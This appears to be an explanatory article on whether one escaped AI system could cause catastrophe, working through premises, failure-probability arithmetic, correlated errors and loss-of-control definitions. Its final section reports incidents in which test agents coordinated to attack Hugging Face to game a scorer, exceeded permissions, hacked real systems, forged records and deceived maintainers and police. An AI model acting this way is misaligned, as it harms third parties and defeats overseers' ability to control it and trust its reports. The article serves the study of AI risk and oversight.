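# Could a single uncontrolled AI system cause a catastrophe? The argument from one escape and from exponential progress

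## The argument and its terms

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers argue that humanity could lose control of AI if a single system escapes, so people have to keep every capable system in check to prevent a catastrophe. They add that the dangerous point could be close because AI's abilities have been growing exponentially. In the early decades of computing, Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener already voiced the general worry about losing control of AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the science by an international group of experts.

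The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* set out the argument explicitly. He called an AI potentially rogue if it acts autonomously and could do catastrophic harm to a large part of humanity. He reasoned that brains are biological machines, so a machine with human-level learning is possible. Such a machine would generally surpass people because it could copy itself onto other computers and pool what the copies learned. Once the method for building a rogue AI is public, he argued, one person or a small group intent on mass killing could build one. A nuclear bomb, by contrast, takes huge capital and expertise and destroys one city or region. Malice is not essential either, since a company or an army could give an autonomous system a badly specified goal and cause a disaster unintentionally. Bengio granted that no AI system at the time was capable of such harm.

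An older scenario, best known from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), involves the first machine to get so far ahead that nobody could oppose it. Bostrom called this lead a decisive strategic advantage. His single system matters because it is the strongest, whereas the one in Bengio's recipe scenario may simply be in the worst hands. Bengio still has the older worry too. In a later post, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he says he is most concerned about an algorithmic improvement that suddenly makes one system far more capable than all the others.

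### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument has five premises.

1. Many capable AI systems will run, and many of them will act on their own.
2. Oversight of at least one of them will fail, and that system will escape.
3. The escaped system could gain the means to cause a catastrophe.
4. Neither people nor other AI systems would stop it in time.
5. AI capability is growing so fast that all this will be true soon.

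In premise 1, a "system" is one or more instances of a model, together with their tools and permissions. A model is a trained set of weights, the numbers that fix how it responds to any input, and an instance is one running copy of it. Similarly, the developer of a map application publishes one program, which millions of phones run separately, and on each phone it can reach whatever data the owner allows. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, without approval of each step. For example, an agent might pick a flight, fill in the forms and pay, rather than only list the available flights. People who expect AI to remain a limited tool in human hands deny premise 1, or at least its second half. So do the experts, mentioned in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), who think that AI will never develop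 the necessary capabilities.

Oversight is the means by which people watch, correct and stop an AI system. An unsanctioned action is any action outside the limits set for a system, whether or not people can then stop it. Escape occurs when a system keeps operating outside its operators' limits and they cannot promptly stop it. Critics of premise 2 answer that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour early. Some add that a large number of systems proves little if their failures are correlated, meaning that they tend to happen together because of a shared cause, such as the same weights. Likewise, a thousand doors with the same flawed lock do not provide a thousand separate tests.

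A catastrophe, in premise 3, is harm on the scale of very many deaths or the lasting loss of humanity's power to decide its future, with extinction as the extreme case. A plague like the Black Death would qualify, but a refinery fire would not. People who expect an escaped system to look for dangerous means usually cite instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. For example, someone who wants to sail round the world and someone who wants to found a school both begin by raising money. Doubters of premise 3 can point to an analogy in the *International AI Safety Report*: computer viruses have long spread in great numbers, almost irreversibly, without bringing down the internet.

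One objection to premise 4 is that people, perhaps with the help of a well-behaved majority of AI systems, would contain the one that escaped. Bengio accepts that safe systems could help but would not rely on them alone. Open-weight models make containment harder because anyone can download the weights and run them without the developer's oversight, and the developer cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

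The dispute over premise 5 is about growth curves. The doubling time is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double; savings at 7% interest take about ten years. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. If a model completes half of the jobs that take a bookkeeper an hour, its time horizon on such work is one hour. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Critics say that the curves may flatten, or that they measure something narrower than the power to escape. In his *FAQ*, Bengio considers the objection that researchers who get close to a goal often discover another large obstacle. He agrees, but answers that nobody can tell whether there is another one this time.

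Premises 1 to 4 form a chain, and a critic has to break only one link. Bengio puts numbers on a similar chain. Let A be the probability that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. Given that, B is the probability that someone deliberately sets it a catastrophic goal, and C the probability that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends nobody intended. D is the probability that existing defences protect us anyway. The risk, if society changes nothing, is then roughly

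A × (1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)) × (1 − D).

With the illustrative values A = 0.5, B = 0.2, C = 0.5 and D = 0.9, the result is 3%. If D is 0.5 instead, the result is 15%, so two people can agree on everything up to the escape and still differ fivefold on the probability of the outcome. The formula treats B and C as independent, which is doubtful. It also has no separate factor for premise 3, so whether the system could actually do the damage is covered only implicitly, by the word "superhuman" and by D.

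### What counts as one system

Much depends on what "one" means in "only one has to escape." If it means one running copy, premise 2 gains support, because a popular model runs in a great many copies and each is an opportunity for escape. But switching off the server stops a single copy unless it has obtained its own weights and machines to run them on. On this reading, the argument depends mostly on premises 3 and 4.

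If a model and all its copies count as one system, there are fewer independent chances of failure, because few developers can afford to train the most capable models. But a failure may occur in every copy at once, and Bengio's point about copies that pool their experience applies in full. The developer might still shut down every copy on its own servers, but it could not shut down copies that others run from open or stolen weights.

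The "one" can also be a group of cooperating agents, possibly from different developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for this by defining loss of control in terms of "one or more" AI systems. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes agents that begin to coordinate without anyone planning it and compete for energy or financial liquidity faster than people can intervene. An overseer who checks agents one at a time could miss this. A group has more means than any of its members, which supports premise 3. But it also requires several failures of oversight, or one cause behind them all, which somewhat weakens the claim that a single failure is enough.

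It is easy to switch between these meanings, using the huge number of copies to support premise 2 and the combined power of a whole model to support premise 3. That reasoning is sound only if one escaped copy could make many more copies of itself or recruit others. Otherwise, the system that is likely to escape is not the one that would be dangerous.

### Degrees of loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is very hard or impossible, as with an introduced species that has spread too far to eradicate. Earlier writers treated loss of control as a threshold, while *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats it as a matter of degree. The difference matters because "only one has to escape" sounds decisive only assuming that every escape is of the worst kind.

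Official definitions differ as well. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an AI coding system that wiped a production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, people have lost control when they cannot "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which covers this case. The definition in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* does not cover it, because it requires that people have no clear path to regaining control, and here they had a short one.

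Stix and colleagues therefore propose three degrees, which they sort by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

| Degree | Severity and persistence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | The wiped database |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but possible | Disruption of critical national infrastructure |
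| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent | Human extinction |

They drew the scheme from 130 works, in which they found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of them concrete enough for a dollar estimate of the damage. Four of the 12 end in extinction. They set the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a United States government risk assessment. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, so none of them counts as a deviation. They used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, which is a weakness because their graph cannot distinguish a brief, enormous disaster from a smaller one that nobody can end. They present the boundaries as rough guides.

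The argument from one escape is about strict loss of control and the most severe cases of bounded loss of control. A pandemic started by an AI system could kill enough people to be a catastrophe even if people eventually contained it. Gruetzemacher notes that losing control with no possibility of regaining it need not end in extinction, though it would probably mean a permanently poor future.

People can also lose control of AI without any system escaping. In passive loss of control, as the *International AI Safety Report* describes it, people hand important decisions to AI systems that are too complex, opaque or fast to check, or they stop checking because they trust the results. Competition can push companies and governments to rely on AI more than they would otherwise choose to. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine control, for instance by hiding what they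 are doing or resisting shutdown, whether or not someone designed them to. The argument concerns the active kind. The passive kind could occur even if every system stayed within its permissions, and it would depend little on the number of systems.

### Estimates of the risk

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger also said that the danger does not come from present models, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*.

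Other estimates circulating that month vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists 99.99% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10% to 25% for Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, around 20% for Elon Musk, and 10% to 20% for Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, considers such a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

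Larger groups are no closer to agreement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how probable it is that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 who answered gave estimates from 0% to 100%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The results depend greatly on who answers. The audience at the event in the paper's title, held at Harvard, gave a mean of 50.5% on nearly the same question before the speakers began, but people who choose to attend an evening on existential risk are not a random sample. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 241 AI models gave estimates that cluster tightly around 10%, but this agreement can mislead because the models learned from much the same human writing and their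 estimates are not independent.

The wording of the question matters just as much. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many experts name no timeframe and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some other existential catastrophe. When the question is instead whether an AI-driven event will kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert puts the probability at 62%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which describes a survey from May and June 2026. Timeframes also change when estimates are retold. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) turned Hubinger's "next decade" into "by 2030".

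Shendruk's main complaint is still serious. Nobody has data on AI-caused extinction, so she calls each figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Hinton, who has given his own estimate, largely agrees and calls such figures wild guesses. Axios adds that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The estimates do show that many people who know the technology well refuse to rule out extinction, and the lack of a base rate supports 0% no more than it supports 10%. But they cannot settle the argument from one escape, because most of them cover everything AI might do, including what people might deliberately do with it, and none shows which of the five premises its author doubts.

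Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to active loss of control. They graded the evidence instead of estimating probabilities, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on evidence from models released up to mid-2025. That grade describes how good the evidence is and does not directly measure how likely the event is. For autonomous replication, the ability that would turn one escaped copy into many, they found only two studies, with conflicting results.

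## Why one failure among many systems might be enough

Premise 2 says that oversight of at least one system will fail. That can be likely even if each system is extremely reliable, simply because there are so many of them. Let p be the probability that a given system escapes within a year, and N the number of systems. Each one stays under control with probability 1 − p. If the systems fail independently, meaning that the failure of one makes the failure of another neither more nor less likely, all N stay under control with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one escapes is therefore

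1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is one in a million and a million systems are running. On average, one system escapes each year, and the chance of at least one escape in a given year is 63%. If p is one in a hundred million, that chance falls to 1%. Engineers measure reliability in "nines" (99.9% is three nines), and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends that people who work on AI do the same. The two values of p above correspond to six and eight nines. Each tenfold increase in N requires one more nine to keep the risk the same.

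Nobody knows the real value of p. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that analysts of catastrophic AI risk usually handle uncertainty with narratives and scenarios rather than explicit probabilities, and that they disagree about the key parameters. The invented numbers therefore only illustrate how the argument works and can't be used to estimate the size of the risk.

Ordinary testing does not help much with a p this small. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a version of the same formula in which each query has its own probability of producing a bad output. They point out that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed models answer billions a day. A developer who sees no failures in 1,000 tests can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Showing with the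 same confidence that it is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

Their remedy is to sample many answers to each test query, estimate how often that query produces the bad behaviour, and extrapolate from the worst queries. This works because the highest probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The method also worked for power-seeking actions. However, it assumes that the test queries resemble the real ones, and a model that behaves better when it recognises a test would break that assumption.

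### Shared flaws

Independence is a poor assumption for copies of one model, because they share any flaw in its weights. If their failures were perfectly correlated, either every copy would escape or none would, and the yearly chance of an escape would be p, one in a million, however many copies were running. Correlation leaves the average number of escaped systems at N × p, or one a year, but makes escapes rarer and larger. Instead of none, one or two systems escaping in most years, a million would escape together about once every million years.

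Real copies are somewhere in between, because they have the same weights but work in different circumstances, for different users and with different permissions. If a flaw appears only in some rare situation, each copy has its own chance of meeting it. Escapes then happen one at a time, and the formula holds fairly well even though every copy has the flaw. If a shared event triggers the flaw, such as an update that reaches every copy overnight, the copies fail together.

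*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the errors of copies of a model match. Copies of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The errors of any two copies had a correlation ρ of about 0.7, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By the formula N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), ten such copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and adding more copies can never raise that number above 1.43. Much of the correlation came from training. In a larger model, preference optimization, a common way of training models to give the answers people prefer, raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. Training meant to make models behave better may therefore also make them more likely to fail in the same way.

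Buying systems from several developers reduces shared failures less than one might expect. Across four families of small models, Begin and colleagues still found a correlation of about 0.4. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of larger models (GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini) on 568 forecasting questions, although some of the answers may have leaked into the training data. Programs written by different models also fail the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent, according to research summarised in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), and errors become more correlated as models become more capable.

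All of this evidence is about wrong answers and faulty programs, not escapes. The "effective number" of 1.4 also can't replace N in the escape formula, because it describes how well errors cancel out when people average many answers, while the chance of at least one rare failure depends on where the correlation comes from. Suppose that in 70% of years all million systems fail together or not at all, and in the other 30% each fails independently. Any two systems then have a correlation of 0.7, yet the yearly chance of at least one escape is still about 19%. If instead the million systems are copies of ten models, and all copies of a model fail together or not at all, the chance is only about one in 100,000. A critic who uses correlation to dispute premise 2 therefore also has to show that it is the kind that makes copies fail at the same moment.

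Correlation between safeguards has the opposite effect, because it raises p. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, any one of which could prevent a disaster by working. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated, which makes nine of the techniques useless. Dung and Mai compared seven real techniques against seven general conditions that might cause a technique to fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that models acting as judges favour models that resemble them, so using one AI model to watch another may have the same weakness.

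### From escape to catastrophe

Let c be the probability that an escape leads to a catastrophe, which depends on what the escaped system can do and on who can stop it. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 − (1 − pc)^N, which is close to N × p × c when that product is small. The table keeps p at one in a million and N at a million, and varies c. The last column is calculated with p, N and c held constant for a century.

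| c | Chance of catastrophe in one year | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (every escape) | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

One failure is enough for an escape by definition, but it is enough for a catastrophe only if c, the chance that an escape causes one, is high. If c were one in ten thousand, a world with an escape nearly every year would still have only a 0.01% chance of catastrophe each year. Someone can therefore accept the argument about large numbers and consistently think the danger is small.

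Whether lone escapes or mass failures are the greater concern also depends on c. If all million copies fail together, the yearly chance of catastrophe cannot exceed p, one in a million, even if a mass escape always causes one. If copies escape independently and c is one in ten thousand, the yearly chance is a hundred times higher than that limit. Mass failure becomes the greater danger only if a lone escape has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. But this comparison uses the same p for both cases, and there is little reason to assume the two probabilities are equal. A training fault that affects a whole model may be far more likely than one in a million.

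### Is a 1% misbehaviour rate acceptable?

In the post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* (2026), the computer scientist David Krueger worries mainly about a single AI system escaping control. Krueger taught at Cambridge, helped set up the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, and considers human extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course, according to an interview by Mattila, *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* He says people who discuss rogue AI now tend to imagine "coordinated failures", in which all copies of a model such as Anthropic's Claude plot in secret and then turn against people at once. He thinks this could happen, but he considers it practically certain that somebody's individual instance of a superintelligent AI will go rogue unless something else changes or kills us first. The instance might do so because its owner tells it to,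 or perhaps because it misreads a command.

Krueger therefore objects to a view he often encounters, that it is "pretty good" if AI systems will lie, cheat, steal or kill only about 1% of the time. He says he has never seen a satisfactory argument that a few rogue systems would be harmless. He does not name the papers he has in mind.

Whether 1% is good depends on what people are counting. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI agents carry out a billion tasks a year and misbehave in 1% of them, or ten million. If one misbehaviour in a hundred million turns into an escape, the chance of an escape in a year is about 10%. If one in ten billion does, the chance is 0.1%. The 1% alone is almost no help in estimating p, because p also depends on how often misbehaviour gets past every other safeguard.

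An average failure rate is the right measure for most purposes, because the damage from any one failure is usually limited. A supermarket that loses 1% of its stock to theft can raise its prices slightly, since no single thief can take the whole shop. The average is the wrong measure when one failure can do unlimited damage, which is why *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* concludes that existential risks "cannot be tolerated even once". An average also doesn't show which tasks make up the 1%. One system might skip a tedious check at random, while another misbehaves only when it has a good chance of getting away with something serious. Both could fail 1% of the time, but only the second looks like it might try to escape.

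Krueger's list is somewhat unfair to the people he criticises, because a model that cheats in 1% of programming tests will not necessarily try to kill people in 1% of other situations. Developers can reasonably accept a low rate of petty misbehaviour if they have separate evidence that serious misbehaviour is far rarer. But that evidence is hard to get, as the figures on testing show.

### Oversight over centuries

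So far the calculation has mostly covered a single year. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) consider how humanity could survive for a few thousand years. They find four main ways: extremely powerful AI proves too difficult to build, humanity bans it, such systems have goals that do not lead them to destroy us, or people reliably detect and disable the systems with destructive goals. They call the last one oversight and think it is unlikely to succeed for that long.

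One failure might be enough because every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and because small risks add up unless they are perfectly correlated. A yearly risk of 0.1% becomes 63% over a thousand years. To keep the thousand-year risk down to 1%, the yearly risk has to be about one in 100,000. Cappelen and colleagues accept that AI could help make AI safer, but they expect safety and danger to grow unevenly, with some new abilities arriving before the protection against them. They also see no natural stopping point, because developers who have a safe system will be tempted to build a more powerful one.

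Even a small yearly risk of catastrophe approaches certainty over time if it stays constant, but not necessarily if it falls. If the risk is 1% this year and drops by a tenth every year, the total risk over all future time is only about 10%. The case against oversight therefore depends on the claims that fallible parts keep the risk above some minimum and that developers will keep using any gain in safety to build more powerful systems. Both claims are plausible, but they don't follow from the arithmetic.

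To estimate the chance of destruction, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each of the four ways to survive fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of success, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is one in ten thousand. They conclude that anyone who dismisses the risk must be very confident in at least some of the ways to survive. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) criticises such "linear" models. He argues that, for someone with no particular view about the ways to survive, the relationships between them make destruction more probable than it first appears. He adds that any estimate suffers from uncertainty about which options and outcomes exist.

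Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, makes a criticism from the opposite direction that bears more directly on the argument from one escape. He objects that the three authors somewhat neglect a world with many superhuman AI systems. They count such a world as a form of oversight, which he considers a poor fit. People might have no control over some of these systems, and many might have harmful goals, but perhaps none could destroy humanity while the others stood in its way. Dung compares this to how humans have not yet caused an existential catastrophe because no individual can, and large groups that might want to cause one find it hard to coordinate. In the terms used above, a large N could come with a low c. Dung concludes that counting ways to survive gives only an upper bound on the risk, because any overlooked way makes the estimate too high. Counting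 ways to be destroyed gives a lower bound, so he recommends using both.

In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept a world of many AIs as a fifth way to survive and offer a simple model in its favour. Suppose a superintelligent AI has probability x of being aligned, meaning that its goals are compatible with human survival. If there is only one such AI, humanity survives with probability x. If there are many, roughly a share x of them are aligned, and if they all bargain instead of fighting, humanity survives and keeps about that share of the world's resources. But the AIs may fight, the misaligned ones may find it easy to destroy humanity anyway, and alignment may make AIs weaker. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne therefore leave open whether one such AI or many would be safer.

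They also agree that their figure is an upper bound, but doubt that it is much too high. They compare their estimate to guessing whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons not to come, such as illness or a better party. They say an unlisted reason is possible but unlikely. The comparison is weak, because people know from experience why guests stay at home, but nobody has experience of living with superhuman AI.

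### Learning from small failures

Accidents have made many technologies safer, and the same could happen here. If minor escapes come before a major one, people can study them and lower p. How much this helps depends heavily on c. If c is one in ten thousand, about ten thousand escapes occur for every catastrophe, so people have many chances to learn. If c is one half, the first or second escape may be the catastrophe.

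Suppose that escapes start at one a year and that people manage to halve p after each one, while the number of systems stays the same. Over a thousand years, there would then be about ten escapes instead of a thousand. If c is one in ten thousand, the chance of a catastrophe falls from almost 10% to 0.1%. If c is one in ten, it falls from near certainty to about 65%. Learning is therefore a strong answer if most escapes are harmless, but a weak one if they are usually disastrous. If failures are perfectly correlated, there are no small escapes to learn from, although people could still learn from unsanctioned actions that stop short of escape.

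Writers on AI safety call a public but survivable failure a warning shot. Early writers often assumed that none would come, and that the situation would go very quickly from apparently fine to lost. *Preparing for a warning shot* finds this less convincing now that AI progress looks more gradual and abilities more uneven. For instance, a system that is good at breaking out of a computer network but bad at hiding the evidence would probably be detected.

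It is less clear that people would react. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* calls it a fantasy that smaller disasters will simply persuade everyone. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that such an event must, among other things, come early enough, happen suddenly, surprise people, be blamed on AI, and turn people against further AI development. People might not blame AI for a pandemic that someone created with it, since scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from. COVID-19 also caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet societies have done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic. Cappelen and colleagues are a little more hopeful, since the Hindenburg disaster did end the development of airships. But they note that cars kill over a million people a year without being banned, and that accidents large enough to change a lot are less likely than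 small ones, which change little.

These authors mostly ask whether an accident would lead to a halt or a ban, but much smaller responses can lower p. A developer can fix a flaw or tighten permissions after an incident the public never hears about, and commercial pressure often favours doing so.

A harder problem is that c may rise while p falls. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, compare AI development to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls later and from a greater height. Likewise, if an AI failure is certain, a safety measure that delays it means the AI will be more powerful when it fails. They present this as a puzzle, not as advice to stop working on safety. They consider the reply that people learn from each fall, but answer that the same reasoning applies to the next climb and that institutions may be too slow to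 apply the lesson. They admit that they have no decisive argument against someone who expects one serious failure to end AI development permanently.

The puzzle depends on the assumption that failure is certain. If safety work can lower the chance that a serious failure ever happens, rather than only postpone it, learning is still useful, but it has to happen in time. Krueger describes an exercise in Washington, based on the published scenario *AI 2027*, in which an AI openly went rogue and the players responded by shutting down AI around the world. This took a few months, and by then a very capable system was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that they had lost. The result reflects what they assumed about such a system, so it is not evidence of what one could really do. But it illustrates how people could understand a warning and act on it, yet still fail because the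 escape that warned them was already the dangerous one.

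## Recorded cases of AI systems acting outside their limits

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. These cases are the most direct evidence so far about premise 2, the claim that oversight will fail somewhere. In the largest case, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

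### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In ExploitGym, each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

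ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. On 8 July, an agent with such a task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there, and about 1,200 had done so by 13 July. They divided the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. About 95% of the agents were instances of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

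Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They wrongly assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it, and roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly for clues about how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so they could have had full marks by handing in the flags they already had. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) recounts that Cotra had assumed instead that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks.

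Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. When it began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them quickly joined in anyway. OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), quotes a few that refused, and some agents tried to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission.

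The attack on Hugging Face ended partly by accident. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven of the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but they don't know which. Hugging Face had meanwhile noticed the intrusion with the help of its AI monitoring, and on 13 July it locked out the remaining agents. Over the next six days, agents broke further into OpenAI's internal network and gained full control of a research cluster. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI did not yet know that the attackers were its own agents, and it began stopping the test runs only after an alert on 19 July.

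Oversight failed only partly because of the agents' skill. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and when security staff rebuilt it, they happened to wipe an earlier message board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents had a new board. OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that they would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate partly supports critics of premise 2, who expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour early. But p, the chance that a given system escapes, has to include the chance that someone leaves the monitoring off.

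The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and fully controlled at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They obtained some private data and various passwords and keys, and copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had traced the attack to OpenAI, reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. The company had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the stolen credentials. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data, but it paused part of its training and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

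This was a failure of hundreds of cooperating agents, so it does not show what one agent could do alone. Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached several of the group's milestones. Most of the agents had the same weights, the same kind of impossible task and access to the same channel, so their failures were strongly correlated, unlike a rare failure in one of many independent systems.

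Still, the message board grew from one agent's request for help, so a single copy can recruit others within hours. The recruits were easy to persuade, since most were copies of the same model with the same problem. It is unclear whether an escaped agent could recruit systems that were working normally for someone else.

Some details of the investigation are uncertain. The investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although instances of that model had joined the attack. They found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out deliberate deception. About 7% of the transcripts also contained false records the agents had created, though those the investigators found were all small, obvious trials. The main account has independent support from Hugging Face, which had reconstructed the intrusion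 from more than 17,000 events in its own logs and concluded that autonomous agents had carried it out from start to finish.

### Agents acting alone

In each of four smaller cases that Anthropic found in its own records, a single instance of Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a security test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test to the real internet. Claude never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done, and in some cases it tried to stop the task. The mistaken belief that everything was simulated cannot fully explain the attacks, because when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance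 of real harm and attacked anyway.

Another case looks more like the lone deceptive agent of the original argument. Techdirt reports that while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Claude Mythos 5, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several human identities to win a real maintainer's approval, and when someone objected in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent deceptive messages to real people, which AISI had never seen before. A security alert exposed it. Techdirt also describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages, in part by posing as its administrator.

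Anthropic reported milder cases on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: running commands on someone else's server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data behind an access restriction, and getting around limits on Claude's own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the four break-ins.

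One of the forms went to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a site that collects information about unsolved murders, it submitted a made-up tip, posing as someone who might know about the case. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report this, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

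Such delays make it less likely that people will learn from small failures, because they first have to notice them. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search had missed it. The company has since acted on these failures. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic filter that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

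### Misbehaviour rates in tests

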